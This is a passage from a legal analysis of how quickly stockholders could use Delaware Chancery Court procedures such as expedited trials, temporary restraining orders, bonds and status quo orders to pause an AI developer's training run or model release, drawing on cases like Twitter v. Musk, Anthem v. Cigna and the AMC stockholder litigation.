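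McCormick issued many binding orders about documents and dates, but she never ordered Musk to buy Twitter. Even the October 28 deadline only meant that if he hadn't bought it by then, a trial would begin in November, between day 112 and day 141. The 97 days from complaint to trial date therefore measure how soon the court was willing to start a trial. Any order to buy Twitter would have come after the trial's scheduled end on day 101, plus however long McCormick needed to decide.

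The trial date may still have influenced Musk, who agreed to complete the purchase about two weeks before it, though it's hard to know how much. A developer facing trial might also agree to pause a run, but it would have less reason to. Musk couldn't get out of the contract by waiting for the October 17 trial, whereas a developer whose run ends in September could finish it before then.

### Would a suit over a training run move as fast?

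McCormick's willingness to hear a scheduling motion in a week and decide it in ten minutes should help any plaintiff with an urgent claim. But a stockholder suing to stop a training run might not get a trial as early as Twitter did, because the stockholder would have no similar expedited cases to cite. The court routinely expedites suits against buyers who refuse to close, and Twitter could cite several that had moved even faster than its own.

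The argument about delay seems stronger for a training run than it was for Twitter. Twitter suffered from uncertainty, but the court could still have ordered the purchase in February if the financing was in place. By then, a 90-day run that began on the day of the complaint would have been over for four months. Musk's lawyers objected that nearly every fast case Twitter cited had either a genuine deadline or a trial date that both sides had accepted. The end of a training run is a genuine deadline, and no contract extends it when someone sues. If the plaintiff could prove when the run would end, that deadline would shorten the schedule.

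Twitter had a signed contract with a section on specific performance. It mainly had to show that Musk was bound by the contract and had no valid reason to leave. A stockholder relying on directors' duties would first have to establish what those duties require, and then show that stopping the run is the right remedy. The developer would probably ask the judge to dismiss the case before anyone exchanged documents, and in *Mody* Vice Chancellor Will chose to hear that kind of motion first. These steps would lengthen the schedule. A charter that clearly prohibited a certain kind of run, or an agreement in which the developer accepted an injunction in advance, would avoid much of the delay.

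Twitter also began with most of its evidence. It had the contract, its correspondence with Musk and its own user data. It hired five law firms to Musk's three. Matthew Jennejohn argued on the CLS Blue Sky Blog shortly after the hearing that judges alone don't explain Chancery's speed, and that this case needed lawyers who could handle hundreds of filings in a few weeks. A stockholder in an AI company might start with little more than a news report, while the developer holds the training plan, the safety tests and the board minutes. Twitter had trouble getting complete text messages from one man, and a stockholder would need far more from a developer that benefits from every week of delay. Gathering that evidence would also lengthen the schedule, both before and after the complaint. But most of it would be inside one company, so the stockholder could save some time by doing without most of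 the subpoenas.

A stockholder also could not count on using evidence from a faster case. William Heresniak, a Twitter stockholder who was suing Musk in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, asked that court on August 12 for faster discovery that he could coordinate with the Delaware case. The court refused 19 days later in its *Order Denying Motion to Expedite Discovery* (2022). Law Street Media's *Court* quotes the federal court as calling the Delaware schedule "extremely fast-paced" for a case of such magnitude.

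The Twitter dispute was also about price and contract terms, which Chancery judges deal with all the time. Experts disagree about whether a training run is too dangerous to continue, and each side would want several expert witnesses. That would lengthen the schedule, though perhaps not by as much as a developer would want. Musk's lawyers asked for a February trial, saying the case raised hard questions of data science. McCormick set the trial for October and gave them data on 9,000 accounts. A judge could similarly limit the evidence in an AI case to a few safety tests and the documents the directors saw. She could limit it further if the plaintiff claimed only that the charter forbids the run, because then nobody would have to prove that the model is dangerous.

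The kind of loss a plaintiff claims also affects whether the court will expedite the case. Twitter's reply brief describes a 2020 suit by WeWork, an office rental company, that the court refused to expedite because damages could make up for the whole loss. A court might refuse to expedite a stockholder's suit over a training run for the same reason, if the complaint is that the run wastes the company's money.

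Twitter sued almost immediately. Its brief describes another case in which the plaintiff waited three weeks to renew a motion for expedition, and the court offered a trial in November instead of September. A stockholder who spends three weeks deciding whether to believe a rumor about a training run could likewise end up with a later trial.

If a stockholder sued on the first day of a 90-day run and got the Twitter schedule, the trial would open a week after the run ended. On the dates Twitter originally wanted, a four-day trial would start on day 69 and leave the judge 18 days to decide before the run ended. The judge could instead hold a preliminary injunction hearing when fact discovery ended on day 62, with much of the trial evidence available and four weeks of training left. If the stockholder heard about the run on day 30 and took ten days to file, fact discovery would end on day 102,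 twelve days after the run finished.

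## Temporary restraining orders: Anthem v. Cigna and Pfizer v. Metsera

If a training run will finish before any trial or preliminary injunction hearing, and the company won't agree to wait, the plaintiff has to ask for a temporary restraining order (TRO). The Court of Chancery can issue one about a day after the dispute reaches it. It granted one that quickly in February 2017 to Anthem, a health insurer whose merger partner, Cigna, was trying to end their deal. In November 2025 it refused a very similar request from the drug company Pfizer.

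### Anthem gets its order in a day

Anthem agreed in July 2015 to buy Cigna, a rival insurer, for $54 billion. The US Justice Department and 11 states sued to stop the deal, and on February 8, 2017 a federal judge in Washington blocked it. Anthem wanted to appeal, but on February 14 Cigna sent Anthem a notice ending the merger agreement and asked Chancery to declare the notice valid. Anthem filed its own suit later that day and asked for a temporary restraining order. At 6:00 the next morning Anthem (2017) announced that it had sued.

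Vice Chancellor Laster heard the motion by telephone at 4:00 that afternoon. A transcript attached to the American Medical Association's *The Anthem-CIGNA Merger* (2017), a letter opposing the deal, shows that he granted the order before the call ended at 5:08. Anthem needed a quick ruling because it had until noon the next day to file its last argument for a fast appeal in Washington, where the Justice Department was already saying that there was no longer a merger to justify an appeal.

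Laster had read both complaints in full but only the termination section of the contract. He told the lawyers that their accounts of the facts were radically different and asked them not to spend the call arguing about the facts. He then went through the three parts of the TRO test.

Laster first considered whether Anthem had a colorable claim. The contract let either company end the agreement if the merger hadn't closed by January 31, and Anthem had extended that date to April 30. Cigna said the extension was invalid because Anthem had broken the contract. Laster replied that nobody had proved a breach yet, and that Cigna had seemed to accept the April date during the federal case. He found Anthem's reading more persuasive for the moment and left who had broken the contract for a later hearing.

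Cigna also argued that Anthem faced no irreparable harm, since the court could order the merger to go ahead after a trial. Laster found this "somewhat astounding". Without an agreement in force, Anthem could lose its appeal and its chance of a settlement with the government long before any trial. The companies had also agreed in the contract that a breach would cause irreparable harm, and Laster told Cigna that parties who don't want such a clause shouldn't sign one.

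Cigna's lawyer was certain that regulators would not approve the merger by April 30. Laster declined to treat approval as impossible and listed unlikely things that had just happened, including the Chicago Cubs' World Series win and the result of the presidential election.

The judge then quickly found that the balance of hardships favored Anthem, because Anthem would lose the deal without the order, while the order would only require Cigna to keep a promise it had already made.

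Laster wrote a very narrow order, a single sentence forbidding Cigna to terminate the contract. Anthem's draft would also have stopped Cigna from doing anything to impede the merger, but Laster crossed that part out because the contract already covered it.

### How a temporary order lasted twelve weeks

| Date in 2017 | Days after the TRO | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 1 day before | Cigna sends its termination notice, and both companies sue |
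| February 15 | 0 | Laster grants the TRO |
| April 10 | 54 | Start of the week in which Laster suggested holding a preliminary injunction hearing |
| April 28 | 72 | A federal appeals court upholds the ban on the merger |
| May 8 | 82 | Laster hears the preliminary injunction motion |
| May 11 | 85 | Laster refuses the injunction but leaves the TRO in force until May 15 |
| May 12 | 86 | Anthem ends the merger agreement, and Cigna sends a notice about three hours later |

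The TRO lasted almost as long as the 89 to 100 days that the largest training runs have taken. Cigna had received notice and argued against the order, so the 10-day limit on orders issued without notice didn't apply. The order set no end date and ran "pending further order of this court". In practice, it lasted as long as the two sides needed to prepare for the next hearing. Laster suggested a date about eight weeks away, and the companies then agreed on a schedule that took nearly twelve.

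A plaintiff who has a TRO also has little reason to hurry. When Laster asked when the next hearing should be, Anthem's lawyer said he could be ready as early as the following week, but that Anthem was "sort of protected" and Cigna might care more about the date. He said that if he had to choose, he would wait until about April 30. Cigna said it wanted a prompt trial, but it also said the case was complicated and full of disputed facts, which is an argument for taking longer.

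A developer would be in a similar position. It would want the TRO lifted quickly, but it would also want enough time to prepare evidence that its model is safe, and the chips would be idle while it prepared.

At the May hearing, ten days after losing its appeal, Anthem asked for another 60 days. Cigna called this an unprecedented freeze on a deal that was already failing (Montgomery, 2017, *Anthem, Cigna Battle In Del. Over $54B Merger Termination*). Laster refused the injunction three days after the hearing, recognizing that his ruling would "effectively end Anthem's path to closing" (Insurance Journal, 2017). He delayed the ruling's effect until noon the following Monday so that Anthem could decide whether to appeal.

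That refusal applied only to the future. By then Cigna had already spent 85 days in an agreement it wanted to leave, and Anthem had used that time to get its appeal heard and decided.

The TRO also had a lasting financial effect. The contract entitled Cigna to $1.85 billion if Cigna ended the agreement because regulators had blocked the deal. On May 11, a Cigna employee started faxing a termination notice as soon as Laster refused the injunction, but stopped when Laster extended the TRO. Anthem ended the agreement the next morning on a different ground that didn't require it to pay the fee. Cigna's notice arrived that afternoon, after the agreement had ended.

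In August 2020, after a trial, Laster ruled that neither company owed the other damages and that Anthem didn't have to pay the fee. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Court of Chancery Finds Neither Cigna Nor Anthem Entitled to Damages* explains that the TRO had stopped Cigna, but not Anthem, from terminating. Cigna objected that a temporary order shouldn't settle contract rights. Laster answered that Cigna had made the order necessary by trying to leave too early. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Cigna Corporation v. Anthem, Inc* (2021) affirmed his decision for the reasons he had given.

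An AI developer that won at the later hearing would likewise be allowed to continue, but it couldn't recover the lost weeks, and a competitor might have released a similar model in the meantime.

For the plaintiff, the main value of a TRO is that it pauses the run while the court considers orders that take longer to get. Suppose a 90-day run has 50 days left when a judge stops it, and the TRO lasts 85 days, as Anthem's did. When the judge rules on the preliminary injunction, the run still has 50 days left. Without the TRO, the company would have finished five weeks before that ruling. So only the first order has to come before the run ends, provided it stays in force until the next one.

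But a TRO on its own only delays the model. If the judge then refuses the injunction, the company can resume training from its last checkpoint and finish 85 days late.

### Pfizer is refused within about a week

Metsera, an American start-up developing obesity drugs, had agreed to let Pfizer buy it. Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, then made a rival offer. The merger agreement let Metsera's directors consider another bid when their duties to stockholders required it, and they were ready to switch to Novo Nordisk's. Pfizer sued at the end of October 2025 and asked for a TRO to stop Metsera from ending the agreement.

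On Tuesday, November 4, Vice Chancellor Zurn declined the request for the time being because it was too early for the court to step in, according to *Pfizer Can't Freeze $9B Weight-Loss Drug Fight For Now* (Rutz, 2025). She refused it on Wednesday. By then, Novo Nordisk's bid had grown from $9 billion to $10 billion.

The court seems to have denied Pfizer a restraining order mainly because Pfizer hadn't supported its claim. Brown (2025), in *Delaware judge won't block Metsera from terminating Pfizer deal, accepting Novo offer*, reports that Pfizer had not made the "requisite showing" that Metsera's directors acted in bad faith or against their advisers' advice. *Pfizer denied restraining order on rival Novo Nordisk in GLP-1 bidding war* (Manufacturing Chemist, 2025) similarly reports that Pfizer hadn't shown that Metsera broke the agreement by considering the new offer.

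Pfizer also hadn't shown that it would suffer immediate irreparable harm, according to Rutz (2025) in *Chancery Won't Let Pfizer Block $10B Novo Bid For Metsera*. This seems to conflict with Laster's view that the loss of a major merger is clearly irreparable. One possible explanation is that Pfizer could still win by paying more. Bloomberg Law's *Pfizer Loses Legal Bid to Block Novo Nordisk's Metsera Offer* (2025) mentions a report from the same evening that Pfizer had matched Novo Nordisk's offer. Anthem had no similar way to save its merger by itself.

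Pfizer responded that the decision did not address the merits of its case and that it would keep pursuing its claims, which it could do because a TRO ruling doesn't end a lawsuit. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Pfizer, Novo Nordisk Battle for Obesity Drug Specialist Metsera* explains that Pfizer also had a second suit in federal court, where it argued that a merger between Novo Nordisk and Metsera would harm competition. A stockholder who fails to get a TRO against a training run could also continue the lawsuit, but training would continue in the meantime, and the stockholder would need a preliminary injunction before the run finished.

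### Which claims can persuade a judge in a day

Laster took about a day to rule and Zurn about a week, both short compared with a 90-day training run. If a stockholder files with a few weeks of training left, the court probably has time to rule on a TRO, so the result depends on how convincing the claim and the harm look before anyone has gathered evidence.

Anthem's claim was well suited to a quick ruling because the main question was whether Anthem had validly extended a date, which the judge could largely answer by reading the contract. Pfizer had to make a case about the motives of Metsera's directors. It knew the contract and the rival offer, but evidence of bad faith would mostly be in the directors' messages and meeting minutes, which a plaintiff can't demand in the first few days.

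A claim that the developer's charter forbids the run is more like Anthem's, since the judge could compare the charter with a description of the run. A stockholder's claim that the directors breached their duties by approving the run is more like Pfizer's, and possibly weaker because of the statutory safe harbor for public benefit corporations. The complaint would need specific facts about what the directors knew, perhaps from a leaked memo or a former employee. A general allegation that the board approved the run despite the model's danger probably wouldn't be enough.

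The low standard for a claim still helps the plaintiff, because a judge could stop a run without first deciding whether the model is dangerous. Laster granted Anthem's TRO without deciding which company was telling the truth, and warned that the case could look very different with more evidence. His list of unlikely events might also help, since a developer would surely say that the feared disaster is very improbable. But he was talking about a small chance of saving something valuable, and it is unclear whether he would treat a small chance of catastrophe the same way.

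The plaintiff would have more trouble with the balance of hardships. Laster kept Cigna in an agreement that it had already lived with for a year and a half. Even so, Cigna's lawyer said the order would harm the company, because a company in limbo can't set its strategy or decide freely how to use its capital. An order to stop training would interrupt work in progress and leave expensive machines idle. Laster wanted to preserve the status quo, and a developer would say that the status quo is that training is under way. The plaintiff would have to persuade the judge that the status quo is that the model doesn't exist yet.

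Anthem also sued on the day it received Cigna's notice, and Cigna's lawyer complained that Anthem's 55-page brief suggested it had been "waiting for this to happen". A stockholder who suspects that a developer will start a forbidden run could also file quickly by writing most of the complaint beforehand and leaving only the facts about the run to add. In the inequality from the start of this report, that would reduce the time to prepare and file from a week or two to perhaps one or two days, but it would not change the notice date.

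### The bond

A plaintiff who convinces the judge may still be unable to afford the security that Rule 65 requires for the order. This is usually a bond, a guarantee of payment, typically from an insurer.

The court sets the amount of the security. *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley et al* (2018), a Delaware Court of Chancery opinion, explains that a wrongly restrained defendant can recover its losses only from the security, and only up to that amount. The opinion therefore repeats the Delaware Supreme Court's advice that judges should "err on the high side".

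That advice comes from *Guzzetta v. Service Corporation of Westover Hills*, available on Justia. A couple in Wilmington bought the house next door to demolish it and make a grassy play area for their children. A neighborhood corporation sued in May 2007 and got a TRO, followed by a preliminary injunction. The couple then asked for security of $10,189.56, based on an itemized list of possible losses, and the judge set it at $5,000. They later asked for almost $80,000.

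In 2010, the Supreme Court held that the bond should be likely to meet or exceed a reasonable estimate of the possible damages (FindLaw, *Guzzetta v. Service Corporation of Westover Hills*). Chancery then raised the amount in July 2011 (Delaware Corporate Law, *Chancery Court Articulates Standards for Injunction Bonds*, 2011).

An AI developer's itemized list would be much longer. Imagine that an order leaves 100,000 chips idle, and assume that an hour of one chip's time is worth $2. The loss per day is:

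100,000 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $4.8 million

Over 90 days, that comes to $432 million. An 85-day order, as long as the one in Anthem, would cost $408 million, and a 30-day order would cost $144 million. At the same price per chip, stopping the much smaller Trinity Large run, which used 2,048 chips, would have cost about $98,000 a day, or $3.2 million for all 33 days.

These figures assume that the chips would sit idle. Unless the order also covered other work, the developer could use them to run experiments or serve customers. If it put half of the chips to equally valuable use, the 90-day loss would fall to $216 million. Idle chips also use less electricity. The plaintiff should raise these points, because a judge who starts from the developer's estimate and errs on the high side will reach a very large number.

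The developer would have its own reasons to argue for a higher figure. Delaying the product might cost it more than the chips. If it expected the model to earn, for illustration, $10 million a day, a 90-day delay would postpone $900 million. Some of that money would still arrive later, so the actual loss would be smaller, but nobody could say by how much after a day or two of argument.

A small shareholder almost certainly could not post a bond like this from their own money. A plaintiff who buys a bond from an insurer pays a yearly fee instead of the full sum, but at an assumed fee of 1%, a $432 million bond would still cost about $4.3 million a year. The insurer would probably also want collateral, in case it had to pay out. Someone with $50,000 of stock has no sensible reason to take that on, since they would bear the whole cost of stopping the run while sharing the benefit with everyone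 else.

LexPlug's *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc*, a summary of an older Delaware case in which a shareholder tried to stop a major corporate transaction, also describes high bonds as a barrier. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the bond amount because it was neither arbitrary nor unreasonable, so a plaintiff can't count on an appeal to reduce it.

The bond doesn't always delay the order, though. In the Guzzetta case, the judge set the security after the injunction had begun. In *Applied Energetics*, the parties agreed to a status quo order on July 20, 2018, and the court set the bond 25 days later, on August 14, according to Delaware Litigation's *Court Determines Amount of Bond for Injunction* (2018). Laster's one-sentence order against Cigna contained nothing about security, and nobody raised it on the call. But a judge is unlikely to overlook a possible loss of $432 million, and a stockholder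 who got the order first and then couldn't post the bond would presumably lose the order.

It is also not entirely clear when the developer could collect on the bond. A Chancery judge remarked in an opinion published by FindLaw that no Delaware court had yet defined "wrongfully enjoined", and that some mistaken orders are unavoidable when judges rule before they have a full record. A stockholder would have to assume that losing the case could mean losing the whole bond.

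A contract can waive the bond requirement. In *DG BF, LLC v. Ray* (vLex), the parties had agreed in advance to do this, and the court wrote that it was unclear under Delaware law whether the restrained party could still claim damages. An investor who negotiates a similar waiver with an AI developer wouldn't need to post a bond, but if damages were available, there would be no bond to limit them. An ordinary stockholder has no such contract.

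That leaves richer plaintiffs, such as pension funds, and cheaper orders. An order requiring the developer to give ten days' notice before release should need very little security. A ten-day halt to training would still cost $48 million at the assumed price, and the plaintiff would need a hearing on a longer order before the ten days ran out.

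## A status quo order: the AMC stockholder case

A stockholder can avoid the emergency hearing, and perhaps the bond, if the company agrees to wait. In 2023, one week after stockholders sued, the cinema chain AMC Entertainment agreed to delay a change to its shares. It had to wait five and a half months, although no judge ruled on whether the stockholders deserved an injunction.

### A vote without consequences

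AMC needed money and wanted to sell stock, but its charter allowed only about 524 million common shares and it had already issued about 518 million. Stockholders had resisted raising the limit in 2021. In 2022 the directors created a new security, AMC Preferred Equity Units (APEs), each with one vote, and sold many of them. They then called a stockholder vote for March 14, 2023 on raising the limit and merging every ten shares into one. These changes would let AMC convert the APEs into common stock.

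The common stockholders complained that APE holders would decide the vote. There were about 930 million APEs. If an APE's owner sent no voting instructions, the firm that held the underlying preferred stock had agreed to vote that APE in the same proportions as the APEs whose owners did. The plaintiffs wrote in their *Unopposed Motion to Lift the Status Quo Order* (2023) that the proposals would have failed without this arrangement.

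A county pension fund and two individual stockholders filed separate suits on February 20. The pension fund asked the court to stop the vote, while the individuals were willing to let it happen if AMC couldn't act on the result.

Vice Chancellor Zurn, who later refused Pfizer's request, spoke to the lawyers three days after the complaints. The financial news service Reorg reports that she set a hearing for March 10 and said it would become a hearing on a temporary restraining order (TRO) if the parties couldn't gather enough evidence for a preliminary injunction by then. Both sides agreed that the vote could go ahead and that any order should focus on the next step, filing the amended charter.

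Four days later they submitted a *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Concerning Plaintiffs’ Motions for Expedited Proceedings* (2023), and Zurn entered the order that day. The order allowed AMC to hold the meeting and count the votes, but provided that it "shall not amend" its charter as a result until she ruled on a preliminary injunction.

| Date in 2023 | Days after the complaints | Event |
|---|---|---|
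| February 20 | 0 | Stockholders file two suits |
| February 27 | 7 | Zurn enters the agreed status quo order |
| March 14 | 22 | Stockholders approve the proposals |
| April 3 | 42 | The plaintiffs announce a settlement and ask Zurn to lift the order |
| April 5 | 44 | Zurn refuses |
| April 27 | 66 | Planned preliminary injunction hearing; the parties file their settlement instead |
| July 21 | 151 | Zurn rejects the settlement |
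| August 11 | 172 | Zurn approves a revised settlement, which lifts the order |
| August 25 | 186 | Planned date of the conversion |

### Why a defendant agrees

The order canceled the March 10 hearing, where AMC would have had to defend itself on a thin record and risk losing the vote as well. AMC helped write the order, which blocked one filing and did not restrict the rest of its business. AMC also got a firm hearing date of April 27.

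AMC must have thought it was giving up little with its promise. It couldn't convert anything before the March 14 vote, so it expected to lose about six weeks, plus however long Zurn took to rule. The stockholders let the vote go ahead, but they got the order without having to prove anything, and its text required no bond. A judge can still require one later, as one did after the agreed order in *Applied Energetics*.

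### Why six weeks became five and a half months

In preparation for the April hearing, AMC's side handed over more than 59,000 pages, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had nine depositions to take in eight days. Before the depositions began, the parties went to a mediator and settled. AMC would give common stockholders one new share for every 7.5 they held. The new shares were worth more than $100 million in total at the time. Both sides then wanted the order lifted so that AMC could issue them.

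Vice Chancellor Zurn refused to lift the status quo order early in *In re AMC Entertainment Holdings, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2023). Anyone who wants such an order lifted early must show good cause. The parties' agreement wasn't enough because the plaintiffs were suing on behalf of all common stockholders, who were entitled to notice and a chance to object before AMC carried out the settlement.

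The parties took until April 27 to file the settlement papers. In July Zurn rejected the deal because it gave up claims belonging to APE holders, and the parties fixed it within a day. She approved the new version in August.

The order had been in force for 35 days when the parties announced their settlement, and it lasted another 130 days while the court reviewed the settlement. The AMC case is therefore weak evidence of how long a judge would delay a company because of the strength of the claim against it. In her August opinion, Zurn (2023) found that the stockholders' fiduciary duty claim had merit but their statutory claim did not.

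Settling a stockholder suit over a training run would probably also require the court's approval, because the court reviews settlements of suits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf. A developer that agreed to pause and then settled by promising more safety tests might have to wait months for that approval before resuming. The developer would be wise to insist on an end date, which AMC's order didn't have.

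### If the defendant won't hold still

If a developer refuses to sign a status quo order, the plaintiff can ask the judge to impose one, and the judge can act quickly. On a Friday in January, Glasscock (2020) called a motion for a status quo order in *Diligence, Inc. v. Nicholas Day* "effectively, a TRO request" and scheduled a hearing for Monday.

Treating the motion as a TRO request may also help the plaintiff, because the merits test for a TRO is easier to meet. Rocket Lawyer's *Plaintiff's Motion for Entry of a Status Quo Order* (2025) quotes the stricter test for a status quo order, then argues that a plausible claim is enough early in a case. Although this is a litigant's argument, the distinction between the two tests does seem unclear.

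A developer can't block a status quo order by agreeing to most of it and disputing the rest indefinitely. *Chancery decides contours of status quo order in proceeding to break deadlock* (2013) describes a dispute between two directors who each owned half of a company's voting stock. They agreed on parts of an order, and the judge decided the rest.

Refusing makes a bond more likely. In *Leon v. Orlando*, according to the Delaware law firm Morris James (2024), the plaintiff had to post a bond to keep an order that stopped a company from transferring certain shares. The court based the bond amount on a recent closing price because the share price might have fallen while the company couldn't sell.

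### The race to finish

A complaint doesn't stop the defendant from doing anything, so a company with a few days of work left may finish before the court acts. AMC couldn't finish that quickly because its stockholder vote was three weeks away.

A party can benefit from finishing before a court acts. In 2008 the mining company Alpha Natural Resources asked for a TRO to reverse steps its merger partner's board had already taken over the timing of stockholder meetings. Vice Chancellor Lamb refused. According to Potter Anderson's *Alpha Natural Resources, Inc. v. Cliffs Natural Resources, Inc*, he compared the request to a mandatory injunction, which the court "does not lightly issue". A court would be just as reluctant to order the deletion of a finished model.

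The plaintiff's best protection is to ask the developer at the first conference to promise to wait until the hearing, even if the hearing is only a few days away. If the developer refuses, the plaintiff can more easily argue that the harm is imminent. The judge can also hold the hearing sooner, and an order can come within a day, as Anthem's did.

The race can also start when a court lifts an order. Zurn lifted the status quo order against AMC on a Friday. AMC Entertainment (2023) reported that it filed the charter amendment the following Monday and scheduled the conversion for August 25, eleven days later. That Wednesday, Rose Izzo, a stockholder who opposed the settlement, asked the Delaware Supreme Court to keep the conversion on hold during her appeal.

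Zurn had already refused the same request. She accepted that Izzo would suffer irreparable harm, since the new shares would trade on the New York Stock Exchange and the transactions would be "difficult, if not impossible, to unwind". But she thought further delay could bankrupt AMC, which would hurt every stockholder. The Delaware Supreme Court deferred to that judgment in *In re AMC Entertainment Holdings, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2023) and refused Izzo's request five days after she made it. The justices also noted that she had waited four days after Zurn's ruling to appeal.

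The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed Zurn's approval of the settlement in May 2024, about nine months after the planned conversion (*In re AMC Entertainment Holdings, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*). An appeal on that schedule would come far too late to stop a release.

### Disputes over who runs a company

Status quo orders are most common when two groups each claim to be in charge of a company. Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law lets the court decide who the rightful directors and officers are. Because the people in control might turn out to have no right to be there, these orders usually limit them to ordinary business until the court rules. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Issues Novel Injunction* explains that the *Numoda* case extended this practice to a suit over whether a company had to issue the stock that would give the plaintiff control.

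McCormick (2023) quotes one such order in *Park G.P., Inc. et al. v. CCSB Financial Corp*, a dispute over the parent company of a bank. The order prohibited new contracts "other than those required in the ordinary course of business operations", and allowed even those only if they didn't significantly change the business. The board then hired new lawyers and replaced a majority of the bank's directors. McCormick allowed the hiring but barred the replacement of the directors.

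The side that objected admitted that the board could hire new lawyers, and disputed only which one it chose. McCormick answered that hiring a lawyer is either ordinary or it isn't, and that she wouldn't use the order to second-guess the board's choice. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff who admits that training models is ordinary for an AI developer would probably fail if it objected only to one particular model.

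Her ruling on the bank's directors is more useful. A plaintiff could argue that a run far larger than any before it, or the company's first model with some dangerous ability, significantly changes the business. The developer would answer that it trains a larger model every year, an argument that is hard to rebut.

The CCSB order's notice provision would also suit a plaintiff. If one side announced a prohibited act and the other objected in time, the act couldn't go ahead without the board's unanimous approval or the court's permission. McCormick ruled 41 days after the objection. A developer that announced a new run under such a clause would have to wait those 41 days, instead of the seven the court normally allows.

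### Does a standstill fit a training run?

AMC postponed only one step and kept its cinemas open, whereas a developer that pauses training starts losing money immediately. AMC's side estimated that having to keep selling APEs instead of common stock would cost it about $100 million a quarter, while the earlier example of 100,000 idle chips came to $432 million over 90 days.

Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, since a mining company also makes money by running computers continuously. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Judgment in Favor of Respondent and Vacating Status Quo Order* ended a control dispute over Coinmint, which ran one of the world's largest mining centers. A status quo order that restricted only acts outside the ordinary course of business would presumably have let Coinmint keep mining, just as it would let an AI developer keep training.

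But an order can name particular machines. Montgomery (2025), in *Host Co. Can't Force Bitcoin Miner From Pa. Property, For Now*, reports a temporary restraining order that barred a hosting company from using or blocking access to more than 20,000 mining machines. That dispute was about who could use the machines, though, so the order didn't need to leave them idle.

The AMC compromise would work much better for a model's release than for its training. The developer could finish and test the model, much as AMC held its vote, and promise not to release it. If it didn't plan to release the model for another two months, the promise wouldn't affect its plans at first, and it might well sign within a week. This would satisfy a plaintiff who is worried about public access, but it wouldn't help one who thinks the model shouldn't exist.

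An example of that second plaintiff is the stockholder from the first section, who hears about a run 60 days before it ends and files ten days later. At AMC's pace, an agreed order would arrive 17 days after the stockholder heard about the run, with 43 days of training left. The injunction hearing would fall on day 76, 16 days after the run ended. The agreement would therefore have to stop the training itself, and a developer is much less likely to agree to that.

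### What the order would have to say

An order against release could read:

> Until the court rules on the motion for a preliminary injunction, the company shall not give anyone outside the company access to Model X, its weights, any copy or checkpoint of them, or any model derived from them.

The company could still use the model internally under this wording. If the plaintiff objects to that too, the order should forbid all use except safety testing.

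An order against training needs more care:

> Until the court rules on the motion for a preliminary injunction, the company shall not, even in the ordinary course of business, change the weights of Model X or of any copy or checkpoint of it, train another model on its outputs, or begin any other training run above a stated size.

The last phrase removes the exception that would otherwise let the run continue. The size limit stops the company from starting a similar model from scratch but allows small experiments. Safety tests don't change the weights, so they could continue.

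A plaintiff who wants to stop both training and release needs an order that prohibits each, since a company barred only from further training could still release its latest checkpoint. The order should also require the company, once the judge lifts it, to give ten days' notice before resuming training or releasing the model. Izzo had time to go to the Supreme Court only because the stock exchange required ten days' notice of the conversion. Without a similar requirement, a developer could release its model the same afternoon the judge lifted the order.

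## Expedited trials that ended in binding orders

A temporary restraining order (TRO) or a status quo order only pauses a training run until a judge decides the case. To stop the run for good, the plaintiff has to win at trial. Twitter's suit had a 97-day schedule but ended before trial. Expedited trials in Chancery led to binding orders for Desktop Metal in 98 days, Vulcan in about 144, and the former owners of a video game studio in 249.

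### An order to complete a merger

Desktop Metal, an American maker of 3D printers, agreed in July 2024 to sell itself to a competitor, Nano Dimension. The last condition for closing, according to *Buyer Shareholders Beware* (2025), was a national security agreement with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Desktop Metal claimed that Nano was stalling on the agreement. Desktop Metal couldn't wait long because it was approaching insolvency, according to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025).

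Desktop Metal sued Nano Dimension in the Delaware Court of Chancery on December 16, 2024. Two weeks later, the court agreed to an expedited trial. Desktop Metal (2025) announced that the trial would be in February, but it opened on March 11 and lasted two days. Chancellor McCormick ruled for Desktop Metal on March 24, five days after the last submission and 98 days after the complaint (*Desktop Metal, Inc. v. Nano Dimension Ltd*, 2025).

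In the order issued with its opinion, the Delaware Court of Chancery gave Nano 48 hours to sign the security agreement in whatever form the committee proposed. It also barred Nano from ending the merger agreement and required it to pay the full price. The contract's end date was March 31, a week away, and McCormick let Desktop Metal extend it if the merger hadn't closed by then. Desktop Metal's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, reports that Nano did not appeal and that the $300 million merger closed on April 2.

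McCormick wrote that, because of the hurry, she had not dealt with all the claims and counterclaims, and she told the lawyers to send her a list of what remained. The order misdates her opinion by a year and gets the committee's name wrong, but its instructions to Nano were clear. In a suit over a training run, a judge could likewise first decide only whether the run may continue and leave the other issues for later.

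### A four-month ban

Martin Marietta and Vulcan were the two largest American producers of the crushed stone and gravel used in roads and buildings. In 2010 they discussed a friendly merger and signed two confidentiality agreements so they could exchange internal information. After the talks failed, Martin Marietta used what it had learned to prepare a hostile bid. It made an offer directly to Vulcan's stockholders and campaigned to elect four new directors at Vulcan's annual meeting on June 1, 2012.

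Martin Marietta announced its bid for Vulcan on December 12, 2011 and went to court the same month. Varottil (2012) explains that the company sued first because it needed to know that a judge wouldn't overturn the bid afterwards. Vulcan filed counterclaims and won on them. An AI developer could also sue first and ask the court to declare that its charter permits a planned run. But that would reveal the run to its opponents before it began, so a developer would probably do this only if someone was already threatening to sue.

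Chancellor Strine held a four-day trial and ruled on May 4, 2012, about three weeks after the lawyers' final argument. The ruling came 144 days after Martin Marietta announced its bid, and the lawsuit was filed at most three weeks after that announcement. According to Justice Jacobs (2012) in *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Company*, the injunction barred Martin Marietta for four months from continuing its offer or its election campaign, taking any other step to acquire control of Vulcan, or breaching the agreements again.

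Strine limited the ban to four months because the main confidentiality agreement had expired on May 3, the day before he ruled. Martin Marietta had pursued its bid from December until that date, while the agreement was still in force, so he made it wait for a similar period afterwards. The bid had run for 143 days, or nearly five months, but Vulcan had asked for a ban of only four, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Decision to Enjoin Martin Marietta's Hostile Bid*, and Strine thought a longer one could have been justified.

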